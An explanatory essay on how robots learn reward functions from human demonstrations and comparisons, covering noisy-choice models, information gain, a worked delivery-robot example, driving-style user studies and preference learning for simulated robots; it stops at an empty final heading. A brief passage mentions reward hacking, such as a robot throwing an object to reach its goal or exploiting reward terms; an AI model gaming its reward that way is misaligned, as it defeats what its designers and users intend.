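# Comparisons versus demonstrations in robot reward learning: human effort, ambiguity and the use of unusual environments

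## How a robot infers a reward from demonstrations and from comparisons

In reward learning, a robot works out what people want from it by observing what they do or by asking them. A *demonstration* is behaviour that a person produces for the robot to learn from, such as driving a car, steering a robot arm with a joystick, or moving the arm through the task by hand. A person can also watch the robot do the task in two ways and pick the better one. That answer is a *comparison*, and the question that prompts it is a *comparison query*.

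Researchers have studied demonstrations for longer than comparisons, under the name *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues, working with simulated cars, argued for comparisons because demonstrations are hard to give. They also argued that the robot should choose its questions and the situations they are set in, because what it learns depends on the situations it meets in training.

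### Trajectories, features and weights

A *trajectory* is one complete run of behaviour, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour, so that the robot can choose the behaviour with the highest score. Robotics researchers usually build the score from *features*, which are measured aspects of a trajectory such as the time taken or the distance kept from a person, and *weights*, the numbers that set how much each feature counts. In the notation of Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a trajectory $\xi$ has feature totals $\Phi(\xi)$ and the reward is

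$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

or in words: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Bıyık and colleagues take the features as given, so the robot has only the weights $\omega$ to learn. That is a bigger assumption than it looks. A robot with no feature for grass will never learn that somebody minds it crossing the lawn, however many questions it asks.

### Why engineers do not simply write the reward

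Demonstrations and comparisons would be unnecessary if an engineer could write down the right weights. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how well engineers had designed rewards for self-driving cars. They gathered 19 publications on driving by reinforcement learning (the method in which software improves by trial and error against a reward) and studied ten of the reward functions closely, mostly by writing to the people who had designed them. One of their checks compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards came with enough detail to score both trips, and seven of those nine gave the higher score to the trip that ended in a crash.

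A harder check is to calculate how rare crashes must be before a reward favours driving over staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving when the driver crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American of 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate of that teenager's crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards.

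Eight of the design teams explained how they chose their weights, and all eight used trial and error. They trained the car, watched it, adjusted the weights and trained it again. Knox and colleagues worry that this overfits, because the engineer corrects whatever goes wrong in the situations tested without knowing how the same weights will affect the car elsewhere.

Good rewards are hard to write for tasks other than driving, too. *RDA* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded mainly for getting an object to its goal, and so may throw the object instead of delivering it safely. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a small test world called Hungry-Thirsty because earlier research had found that even reinforcement learning practitioners struggle to write a good reward for it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists recurring faults in hand-written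 rewards, including terms that count the same thing twice and terms that a robot can exploit.

According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the standard methods of learning a reward from human preferences need large sets of answers, which are often too expensive to collect. So it matters how much a robot can learn from each answer.

### Both kinds of data are choices

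*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the person chooses between the two trajectories they are shown. In a demonstration, the person is shown no options, but implicitly chooses the trajectory they produce from all those open to them.

Demonstrations don't show the options a person chose from, as comparisons do, so the designer has to guess what else the demonstrator could have done and may guess wrong. Suppose someone steers a robot arm along a jerky path because the joystick allows nothing smoother. If the robot's model treats smooth paths as available, the robot will conclude that the person likes jerky motion.

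People also make mistakes, so the robot needs a model of how they err. The usual one is *noisily rational choice*, also called Boltzmann-rational choice: people choose an option more often the higher its reward, and errors are likelier when the rewards are close. For a comparison between $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the probability that the person picks $\xi_1$ is

$$P(\xi_1 \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_1))}{\sum_{i \in \{1,2\}} \exp(\beta R(\xi_i))}$$

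For a demonstration $\xi_D$ the top line has the same form, and the bottom line adds up every trajectory $\xi$ in the set $\Xi$ of those the person could have produced:

$$P(\xi_D \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta R(\xi))}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. When $\beta = 0$, they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards measured in minutes, someone comparing two routes picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by one minute, and 95% of the time if it is better by three.

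Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that a person settles for a good enough option. If the average amount by which the person falls short of the best option is fixed, and nothing else is assumed about them, the exponential form follows. This justifies the formula as a cautious default, but it is not evidence that people really err this way. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people faced with risk were consistently too cautious or consistently too bold. An error that always leans in one direction does not average out over many answers, and the robot will wrongly infer a preference from it.

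### From an answer to a belief

The robot starts with a belief, a probability for each candidate reward function. After the person makes a choice $c$, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales so that the total is one. This is Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(c \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

The rule is the same for both kinds of data, so a robot can mix them freely.

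If the person never errs, the update simply rules out every reward that is inconsistent with their choice. A comparison imposes one condition, that the chosen trajectory scores at least as high as the rejected one. A demonstration imposes one such condition for every trajectory the person could have chosen instead. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. Someone who prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, when both end at the goal, rules out the rewards on which walking over the rug is good. This choice doesn't reveal whether reaching the goal is good, because both paths reach it. A demonstration in the same room also rules out the rewards on which reaching the goal is bad, because some of the alternative trajectories never reach it.

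Often several reward functions fit the data. If they would lead to different behaviour in some situation, the reward is *ambiguous*, or unidentifiable. In *active querying*, the learner chooses each question based on what it expects to learn from the answer, aiming to remove the ambiguity in as few questions as possible.

To choose well, the robot needs a measure of what a question is worth before anyone answers it. The standard one is *information gain*, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, counted in bits: one bit for a fair coin, zero for a certainty. Bıyık and colleagues put the formula in a convenient form:

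$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big(H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big)$$

The first term measures the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second measures the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights that person might have. So a good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has only narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 mph, and asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph would be better. The answer would cut the range in half, but no person could say which of two such similar speeds they prefer.

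An older rule, *volume removal*, picks the query whose answer rules out most of the remaining candidates. It doesn't account for how hard the query is for the person to answer. The same researchers prove that showing the identical trajectory twice is an optimal query under this rule, even though it scores zero under information gain.

The formula also implies that a comparison query yields at most one bit of information, because its answer takes one of two values and the entropy of a two-way outcome never exceeds one bit. If the person never errs, the second term is zero and the comparison yields exactly the entropy of its answer, which is one bit when both answers are equally likely and less otherwise. If the person sometimes errs, the robot subtracts the second term from that entropy, so the value still cannot exceed one bit.

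A demonstration can convey far more information than a comparison. A walk of ten steps with four directions at each step allows $4^{10}$ trajectories, about a million, and identifying one of a million equally likely trajectories gives 20 bits. Real demonstrations convey much less than that, because most of those walks are aimless under any sensible reward and because no answer can remove more uncertainty than the robot had to begin with. They still convey more than comparisons. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that this is because a demonstration shows the person's action at every time step, while a comparison shows only one choice. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback at once, gives a rough idea of how many comparisons it takes to match a demonstration. It uses 64 comparisons to one demonstration in grid worlds, and 256 to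 32 in a lunar-landing task.

### A delivery robot in three streets

A delivery robot can reach a house by the pavement or by cutting across grass. Its reward is minus the minutes taken, minus $w$ times the metres of grass crossed. The robot does not know $w$, which is equally likely to be 0 (the owner does not care about grass), 0.05 (ten metres of grass are as bad as half a minute's delay) or 0.2 (ten metres are as bad as two minutes). It therefore starts with $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. In each street below, the pavement takes 10 minutes and the short cut crosses 30 metres of grass. The streets differ only in how long the short cut takes.

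| Street | Pavement, any $w$ | Grass, $w = 0$ | Grass, $w = 0.05$ | Grass, $w = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: grass route takes 12 min | −10 | −12 | −13.5 | −18 |
| Unusual: grass route takes 7 min | −10 | −7 | −8.5 | −13 |
| Second unusual: grass route takes 9 min | −10 | −9 | −10.5 | −15 |

In the ordinary street, the pavement is the better choice whatever weight the owner gives to grass. An owner who never errs will therefore always answer "pavement", and the robot learns nothing about that weight, however many times it asks.

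On the 7-minute street, by contrast, an owner with $w = 0$ or $w = 0.05$ prefers the grass, and an owner with $w = 0.2$ prefers the pavement. The robot expects "grass" with probability two thirds, so the answer provides 0.92 bits on average. If the answer is "grass", a question about the 9-minute street then determines $w$, because only an owner with $w = 0$ still takes the short cut there. The two remaining candidates are equally likely, so that question provides one bit, the most a comparison can give.

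Owners sometimes make mistakes, though. Under the noisy model with $\beta = 1$, an owner in the ordinary street picks the pavement with probability 0.88, 0.97 or 0.9997, depending on $w$. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.28 bits and the owner's own uncertainty averages 0.24 bits, so the answer gives the robot 0.04 bits on average. The ordinary street now provides a little information because someone who dislikes grass is slightly less likely to pick it by mistake. In the 7-minute street, the probabilities of picking grass are 0.95, 0.82 and 0.05. The same subtraction gives 0.97 minus 0.41, or 0.56 bits, which is more than twelve times as much information from one answer.

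Noise matters more on the 9-minute street. After a "grass" answer in the 7-minute street, Bayes' rule gives the three weights probabilities of about 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03. Asking next about the 9-minute street is worth only 0.12 bits, down from a full bit without noise. An owner with $w = 0$ gains just one minute there by taking the grass, and an owner with $w = 0.05$ gains only half a minute by avoiding it, so both will often pick the wrong route. If the short cut instead crosses 200 metres of grass and takes 5 minutes, the same two owners prefer opposite routes by five minutes each, and a question there is worth about 0.94 bits.

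A "pavement" answer in the 7-minute street is also informative, even though the pavement scores −10 under every weight. The owner gave up three minutes by choosing it, and the choice formula accounts for those minutes in its denominator. With the denominator included, the robot's belief in $w = 0.2$ rises from a third to about 0.81. Bıyık and colleagues omit the denominator when they write the belief that a robot forms from demonstrations, presumably because summing over every possible trajectory is seldom practical. In this street, the omission would mean that a demonstration of the pavement route left the robot's belief unchanged.

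### The kind of answer and the choice of situation

Suppose the owner instead takes the controls in the 7-minute street and drives the robot to the house. Only two routes are open, the same two that the comparison query displayed, so the choice formula is the same and the demonstration also provides 0.56 bits. In the ordinary street, a demonstration would provide 0.04 bits, again the same as the comparison. The amount of information here depends on the street, not on whether the owner gives a demonstration or answers a comparison query.

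What kind of answer the person gives and who picks the situation are separate decisions. A robot that asks comparison queries often composes the scene as well, while demonstrations tend to come from wherever the person happened to be. But a robot can also ask for comparisons in ordinary streets, or for a demonstration in a strange one. *Environment design* is choosing or building the situation so that candidate rewards imply different behaviour. An *unusual environment* is a situation seldom met in ordinary use, selected because it distinguishes candidate rewards that imply the same behaviour in ordinary situations.

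Jeon and colleagues ran a small experiment in simulated grid worlds, where the learner chose the start and goal for each demonstration and each comparison so as to leave the fewest candidate rewards. Demonstrations ruled out candidates fastest at first, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustment. The answers came from simulated people who never made mistakes, so the result shows how informative the answers were but not how much effort they would take. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use an algorithm that selects environments first and then selects feedback within them. The person can also change the environment. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), someone unhappy with what the robot is doing can rearrange the scene instead of pushing the arm.

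The separation is imperfect, and small changes to the streets can remove it. With a third route added to a street, the pavement might take 10 minutes, a cut across the corner 8 minutes with 20 metres of grass, and the straight line 7 minutes with 50 metres of grass. An owner with $w = 0$ goes straight across, one with $w = 0.05$ cuts the corner, and one with $w = 0.2$ stays on the pavement. A single faultless demonstration then identifies $w$ and gives the full 1.58 bits, while a comparison between any two of the routes gives 0.92.

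An advantage of comparisons is that the robot can show routes that nobody would choose to drive. If the ordinary street also had a 14-minute detour that stayed on the pavement, every demonstrator would still take the 10-minute pavement route and reveal nothing. But a robot that asked its owner to compare the detour with the 12-minute grass route would gain 0.92 bits of information, since only an owner with $w = 0.2$ would prefer the detour.

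The equality also depends on people being as accurate when they demonstrate as when they compare, and with a real robot they may well not be. By default, Bıyık and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 for demonstrations, against an implicit 1 for comparisons. With those values, the demonstration in the 7-minute street example gives less than a thousandth of a bit, down from 0.56 bits. The values are a modelling choice and nobody measured them on delivery robots, but they show how strongly the information from a demonstration depends on whether people can do what they are trying to show.

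The case for comparisons therefore rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that comparisons take people less effort than demonstrations do. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes researchers measuring that effort as the number of answers, the time each answer takes, or the mental load on the person, and a method that does well on one measure can do badly on another. The second claim is that comparisons reduce ambiguity, leaving fewer candidate reward functions than demonstrations would. The third is that unusual environments reduce ambiguity further, and the delivery robot example suggests they should do so whether the person is answering questions or driving.

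## Driving style: comparisons composed by the robot

Driving demonstrations take people very little effort, since they produce them whenever they drive. Saving effort is therefore probably not the reason for a self-driving car to ask its owner to compare trajectories. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested another possible reason, which is that people may not want a car that drives as they do.

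### Passengers in a recording of their own driving

The researchers recruited 15 students to drive a simulator with a projection screen, steering wheel and pedals. After some practice, each student spent 15 to 20 minutes driving a 9.6-mile route through 14 everyday situations, such as merging onto an expressway, getting stuck behind a slow car and turning left at traffic lights. They later returned as passengers and rode through six of these situations, combined into four test tasks. They rode through each task four times, with a different driving style each time. One car drove aggressively, one drove defensively, one copied another participant, and one replayed the passenger's own driving from the first session. Nobody told the passengers that their own driving was among the four.

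In pilot sessions, a few people recognised themselves from quirks of the simulator. One remembered having to stop at a junction after pressing a tight brake too early. To prevent this, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, adjusted the brake and the steering, and smoothed some of the sideways wobble out of the expressway recordings.

The researchers measured each style with a defensiveness score, which averages features such as the distance to the car in front, the gap when changing lanes and the speed at a junction. The passengers rated every ride on measures that included how much they would want it for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving.

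On average, the 15 participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. They also tended to mistake the style they liked for their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they believed was theirs correlated strongly with the one they preferred (0.86) and much less with how they had actually driven (0.40).

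Fifteen students in a simulator are a small basis for a claim about drivers. When the tasks were analyzed separately, the difference was significant in only two of the four. In another, where a slowing car forces a lane change, the average preference was reversed because several people had driven more cautiously than even the defensive car. One of them, not knowing that the driving was their own, complained that the car left more room than they would have. The significance test also treats about 60 preferences from 15 people as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. And some passengers may have disliked their own recording because they had handled an unfamiliar brake badly, which reflects skill more than style. The direction of the result is still plausible, since Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when somebody else was in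 control.

### What inverse reinforcement learning would learn from these drivers

The choice formula for demonstrations assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing, with some errors, the same reward that the robot should adopt. Suppose someone follows other cars at a gap of 1.2 seconds but, as a passenger, would want 2 seconds. IRL will look for weights under which 1.2 seconds is the best gap, and more hours of driving will only strengthen that inference. The formula allows for errors scattered around the gap the person wants, but this driver always follows more closely than that. IRL could therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly and still produce a car that follows too closely for its owner's comfort.

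This problem is different from ambiguity, because even if only one reward fits the data, it may be the wrong one. Putting the driver in unusual traffic would only show the robot more exactly how that person drives. The robot needs a different kind of answer from the person, such as a comparison.

Which kind is right depends on what the reward is for. A car predicting the driver in the next lane needs a model of how people act, regardless of what they would enjoy as passengers. In her doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) uses comparisons to estimate how far off a model of a human driver might be, and notes that the preferences people express in comparisons may differ from the reward they would follow in practice.

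Comparisons do not necessarily reveal what a passenger wants. Participants in the driving-style experiment rode through each expressway task for about four minutes per style, whereas someone who watches two short simulated runs on a screen may overlook a closeness to other traffic that would bother them in the car. A car also should not follow every preference. Some drivers like to roll slowly through stop signs, which is illegal, and a system that learns only from their answers would learn to do the same.

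### How the robot composes a question

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons for a different reason, which was that demonstrations are difficult to give. Their examples are moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. They add that people find it hard to put a number on how good a trajectory is. They let the robot choose its questions because the learned reward depends on what the robot encounters in training, an argument that would apply just as well to a robot that asked for demonstrations.

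The reward is again a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights $w$. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, by Katz, Maleki and colleagues, reuses the driving simulation and lists four typical features: keeping to a lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and staying clear of the other car. Engineers write these by hand.

Suppose the robot shows the owner trajectories A and B in the same traffic. Let $\varphi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$ be the difference between their feature totals, and let $I$ be $+1$ if the owner picks A and $-1$ if the owner picks B. The probability of the answer is

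$$P(I \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-I\, w \cdot \varphi)}$$

This is the noisily rational formula for comparisons with $\beta = 1$, rearranged. As the answers come in, Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities together, which adds their logarithms. Each logarithm is a concave function of $w$ (it curves downwards everywhere), and so is their sum. This means that if the robot starts from a uniform belief, its belief is always log-concave and has a single peak, however many answers come in and however much they conflict. The robot can represent this belief with a sample of weight vectors, with no second peak to miss.

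To choose a question, Sadigh and colleagues use volume removal. If people never made mistakes, each answer would cut the space of candidate weights along a flat plane and discard everything on one side. Since people do make mistakes, the robot scales candidates down without deleting them, and the volume removed is the amount of belief lost before it rescales. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, write this out. An answer $a$ removes $1 - P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the probability of that answer averaged over the robot's belief. The robot doesn't know which answer it will get, so it takes the average over both. If $p$ is the probability that the owner picks A, then

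$$\text{expected volume removed} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The expected amount removed is largest, at one half, when the robot thinks the two answers are equally likely. For the delivery robot with noisy owners, a question about the ordinary street would remove 0.09 on average and one about the unusual 7-minute street would remove 0.48, so the rule selects the unusual street, as information gain did. The formula leaves out the owner's uncertainty, a flaw that led *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) to use information gain instead.

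Sadigh and colleagues have the robot compose each question from scratch, whereas many active learners choose the best question from a fixed list. A trajectory depends on where the cars start and which control inputs they receive, and a small change in the inputs makes a small change in the features. The robot can therefore begin with arbitrary inputs for A and B, run both through a model of how the car moves, and compute $\varphi$. It then scores the question against its sample of weights and repeatedly adjusts the inputs to raise the score, until no small change improves it. Because the model generates every candidate, the owner sees only trajectories that the car could physically drive.

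A search like this can settle on a question that is better than similar questions but not the best overall. Katz and colleagues' method of generating trajectories has the same problem, so they run their search from ten random starting points and keep the best result. The search also takes computing time, and the owner has to wait for it. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, shorten the wait by generating questions in batches, but a question then can't take account of answers to others in its batch.

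Sadigh and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of questions needed for the weights to converge. The bound assumes that the features are given, the weights never change and people err as the formula predicts. Even a faultless answer to an ideal question only halves the remaining volume of possible weights, so the robot needs at least seven answers to shrink that volume to 1% of its original size.

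Convergence means finding the best weights for the features the robot has. Sadigh acknowledges in her dissertation that a person's true reward may not be a weighted sum of hand-written features, or the designers may have left a feature out. In either case, the method may never learn the true reward.

### Unusual behaviour or unusual traffic

A robot composing a driving question could choose where the cars start, what the other car does, and the two sets of control inputs for its own car. If it can change only its own car's inputs, it can show strange behaviour, such as a swerve on an open road, but it cannot change the traffic. To find out how an owner wants the car to respond when somebody cuts in, it must also be able to control the other car.

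Sadigh and colleagues describe their questions as trajectories in environments with other moving agents, and Katz and colleagues describe the optimisation as a search over control inputs. Later experiments with this kind of simulation gave the robot little or no control over the traffic when it asked questions. In the study by Katz and colleagues, the other car moves from the right lane to the middle lane in the same way in every question. Basu, Singhal and Dragan prepared 40 environments in advance and combined them with 19 plausible reward functions into a pool of 7,000 questions. Their robot could choose among those environments but not build new ones. These two experiments therefore provide evidence mostly about composing behaviour, and only weak evidence about searching for unusual situations. Methods that optimise the whole environment came later.

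The behaviour a robot composes can be very strange, as in a question Katz and colleagues show from the driving simulation, which the information-gain rule produced. In the first trajectory the car crashes into the other vehicle repeatedly, and in the second it leaves the road and starts driving backwards. The robot would learn something from the answer about how the owner weighs collisions against staying in lane. But people don't expect a car to offer that choice, and their answers may not follow the same weights as their preferences about ordinary overtaking.

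Their alternative is to show only trajectories that would be the best available under some set of weights. From its sample, the robot picks the two weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ that maximise

$$P(w_i)\,P(w_j) + \mu\,\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$$

The product favours weights that the owner may well have, and the other term, with its importance set by $\mu$, favours pairs that differ enough for the owner to notice. The robot then computes the best trajectory for each vector and asks the owner to compare the two trajectories. This makes the questions more realistic but gives up some of the advantage of comparisons over demonstrations. A delivery robot following this rule could never have asked about the 14-minute detour, because no owner would choose it.

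### Similar drivers or missing features

In simulation, the method of Sadigh and colleagues converged on the desired reward faster than both methods that did not actively choose their questions and methods that did not compose them. This supports letting the robot decide what to ask, but it does not show that comparisons are better than demonstrations, because the alternatives also learned from comparisons.

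The team then tested the method on people. According to Katz and colleagues, the participants ended up with similar reward functions. The cars drove safely, but the best trajectory for one participant was almost indistinguishable from the best for another. That is an awkward result for a method meant to learn personal preferences. Perhaps the participants wanted much the same thing, or perhaps the features were too crude to capture how they differed.

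Katz and colleagues investigated this with 15 licensed drivers, who each answered 100 actively chosen questions and then a standard set of 75 test questions. With only the hand-written features, the best trajectories were again nearly identical for everyone except one person, who had picked so many backward-driving trajectories that the car began by reversing. The researchers then added one more feature, which a small neural network learned from each driver's answers. Predictions on the test questions improved for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%, and the best trajectories began to differ.

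So the hand-written features were leaving something out. It doesn't follow that the drivers differed in what they wanted, because a defect that affected everybody would produce the same improvement. The collision feature looks like one. If the two cars are $\Delta x$ apart across the road and $\Delta y$ apart along it, its value is

$$-\exp\!\big(-(7\,\Delta x^2 + 3\,\Delta y^2)\big)$$

Two cars in the same place score $-1$. The centres of neighbouring lanes are 0.17 units apart in this simulation, so a car driving alongside another in the next lane scores $-0.82$. An owner who fears crashes but doesn't mind overtaking can't express that through the weight on this feature, because any weight large enough to rule out crashes makes overtaking nearly as bad. A neural network could make the same correction for every driver.

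Some of the variety among the new trajectories may also come from the training, as 70 answers are not many for a network with 100 hidden units. A more direct test of personal taste would be to check how well the feature learned from one driver predicts another driver's answers. If it did as well as the second driver's own feature, the two drivers probably had similar tastes. The driving-style experiment gives some reason to expect this, since its passengers drove differently but tended to prefer a defensive car.

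### Asking for the reason as well

Each answer to a comparison query gives at most one bit of information. Basu, Singhal and Dragan try to get more from each query by also asking the owner which feature was most responsible for the choice. With seven features, that second answer could give up to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ additional bits.

The robot needs a model of this answer too. For each feature, it multiplies the owner's weight by the size of the difference between the two trajectories. The larger the result, the likelier the owner is to name that feature:

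$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w_f\, |\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(\beta\, w_i\, |\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|\big)}$$

Suppose trajectory A is one unit better than B on speed and on lane keeping, and one unit worse on distance to the other car. One possible owner has a weight of 2 on speed, 0 on lane keeping and 1 on distance. Another has 0 on speed, 2 on lane keeping and 1 on distance. Both prefer A by one unit of reward, so the robot can't tell them apart from their choices alone, however often it repeats the comparison. With $\beta = 1$, the owner who cares about speed names speed as the reason 67% of the time and lane keeping 9% of the time. These figures are reversed for the other owner. If the robot initially thinks the two owners equally likely, it gains about 0.36 bits from the reason and none from the choice.

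In simulations with up to 40 questions, the robot learned faster when it also asked for the reason behind each choice, whether the simulated people were perfect or made mistakes. In a pilot study with a few real users, people were unexpectedly also better at the comparison itself when they gave a reason. Their estimated reliability $\beta$ was 1.6 when they only compared and 5.65 when they also gave a reason. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means picking the better one 69% of the time and 94% of the time, respectively. Thinking about reasons may have sharpened people's judgement, but the robot also chose different questions in the two conditions. When it was going to ask for a reason, it favoured trajectories that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

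Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten test environments, the researchers showed them the best trajectory under each of the two learned rewards, and the students chose the trajectory from the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time. Both methods used 20 questions, but 20 questions with reasons can take 40 answers. A comparison at equal effort would have given the plain method more than 20 questions, perhaps as many as 40. Most participants rated the questions about features as very useful, and most thought that answering them made comparing easier.

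Letting people skip the reason when they were unsure also helped in simulation. In one example, it raised the probability that the robot gave to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. When the robot also took likely skips into account in choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.003 instead of rising further. The researchers suspect that volume removal works badly with a model of people that includes skipping. The method also needs features that an owner can understand and name, such as "distance to other cars", which may rule out features that a neural network has learned from raw data.

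### Preferences that change during a journey

In the driving-style experiment, the difference between people's own style and the style they preferred changed significantly from task to task, and Basu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the driving context. This is another difficulty for a car that learns a single set of weights, although fixed weights can handle some of the variation. An owner whose weights on time and distance never change may still want a long gap on an empty expressway and a short one in a queue, because a long gap loses more time in a queue. Fixed weights fail only when the owner's weights change with the context.

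Basu's doctoral dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), describes how a passenger's preferences might change during a drive. A passenger is content to let another driver merge, but then that driver does something frustrating and the passenger wants the car to speed up and overtake. A robot that assumes a single reward will treat one of these preferences as a mistake. Basu instead asks the passenger a series of connected comparisons and learns separate weights for a cooperative mode and an aggressive one.

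When Basu tested this on real users, the weights for the two modes did not differ significantly for individual people. Between users, the weights varied widely for keeping to the centre of the lane and for distance from the edge of the road, but were very similar for speed and for avoiding collisions. A driving simulation whose features mostly concern speed and collisions would therefore make its users look more alike than they are.

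## Simulated robots and Atari games: comparisons for tasks people cannot perform

In the driving studies, everyone could drive, and engineers had listed in advance the features that might matter. Neither is true of some tasks, such as making Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg, do backflips. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with Hopper because its body is so unlike a human's that it is too hard to control, and it is unclear what features would define a good one. But almost anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed a way to learn such tasks from comparisons alone.

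### A reward function without hand-made features

The reward function here is a neural network. It takes what the robot observes and does at each moment (in Atari games, the last four frames) and outputs a number. The reward for a clip is the sum of those numbers. A second network, the *policy*, chooses the robot's actions.

Training runs as a loop. The policy acts in the simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the predicted reward. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picks the better clip, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". The reward network trains on all the answers so far, and the policy continues learning from the updated reward.

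The noisily rational formula again models the person, with the network's predicted reward for each clip in place of weighted features. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, so it is 0.1 for an answer predicted with 90% probability and 2.3 for one predicted with 10%. Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random. This raises the predicted chance of someone picking the worse of two clips whose rewards differ by five from 0.7% to 5.6%, so an accidental click distorts the learned reward less.

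### Choosing which clips to show

A robot with a few weights to learn can keep a probability for each candidate reward, but that is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Christiano and colleagues instead train three reward networks on different random samples of the person's answers and treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty. They draw ten times as many pairs of clips as they need and show the person the pairs on which the three predictions vary most.

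Suppose the three networks give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of beating clip B, while all three predict 50% for another pair. Volume removal would rate the two pairs equally because the average prediction is 50% for both. But an answer about the second pair would give no information about which network is right, since all three make the same prediction. An answer about the first pair would give 0.35 bits if each network is equally likely to be right. Selecting for disagreement therefore favours the first pair, as selecting for information gain would.

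In practice the rule did not help reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that it performed worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks, and they call it a crude approximation. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw no improvement over random choice and went back to it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reports that asking about uncertain pairs helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk but made little difference on simpler tasks.

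Part of the explanation may be that the program can only pick from clips the policy has already produced, whereas the car of Sadigh and colleagues generated its own questions. The two clips in a pair also usually start from different situations that nobody selected. These experiments therefore test comparisons as a type of feedback, with almost no design of the situations being compared.

### How many answers it took

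Christiano and colleagues first used eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the robots. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. For seven Atari games, people gave 5,500 comparisons per game. In both sets of tasks, the clips people compared covered less than 1% of the program's experience. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

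Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. In about the same time, 800 comparisons taught a two-legged simulated robot to run forward on one leg. About 1,300 taught an agent in the racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and they judged the results by eye because there was no true reward to check against.

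Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than simulated answers computed from the true reward. On the robot tasks they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except with a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and it learned faster from those answers than from the true reward. In Q*bert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, the agent never got past the first level when trained on human answers, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

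People comparing video clips can also judge only what the clips show. The standard rewards for these robots penalise large forces in the joints, which aren't visible on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties before the experiment. An owner who cares about wear on a robot's motors could not teach the robot to limit it by comparing clips.

### Adding demonstrations in nine Atari games

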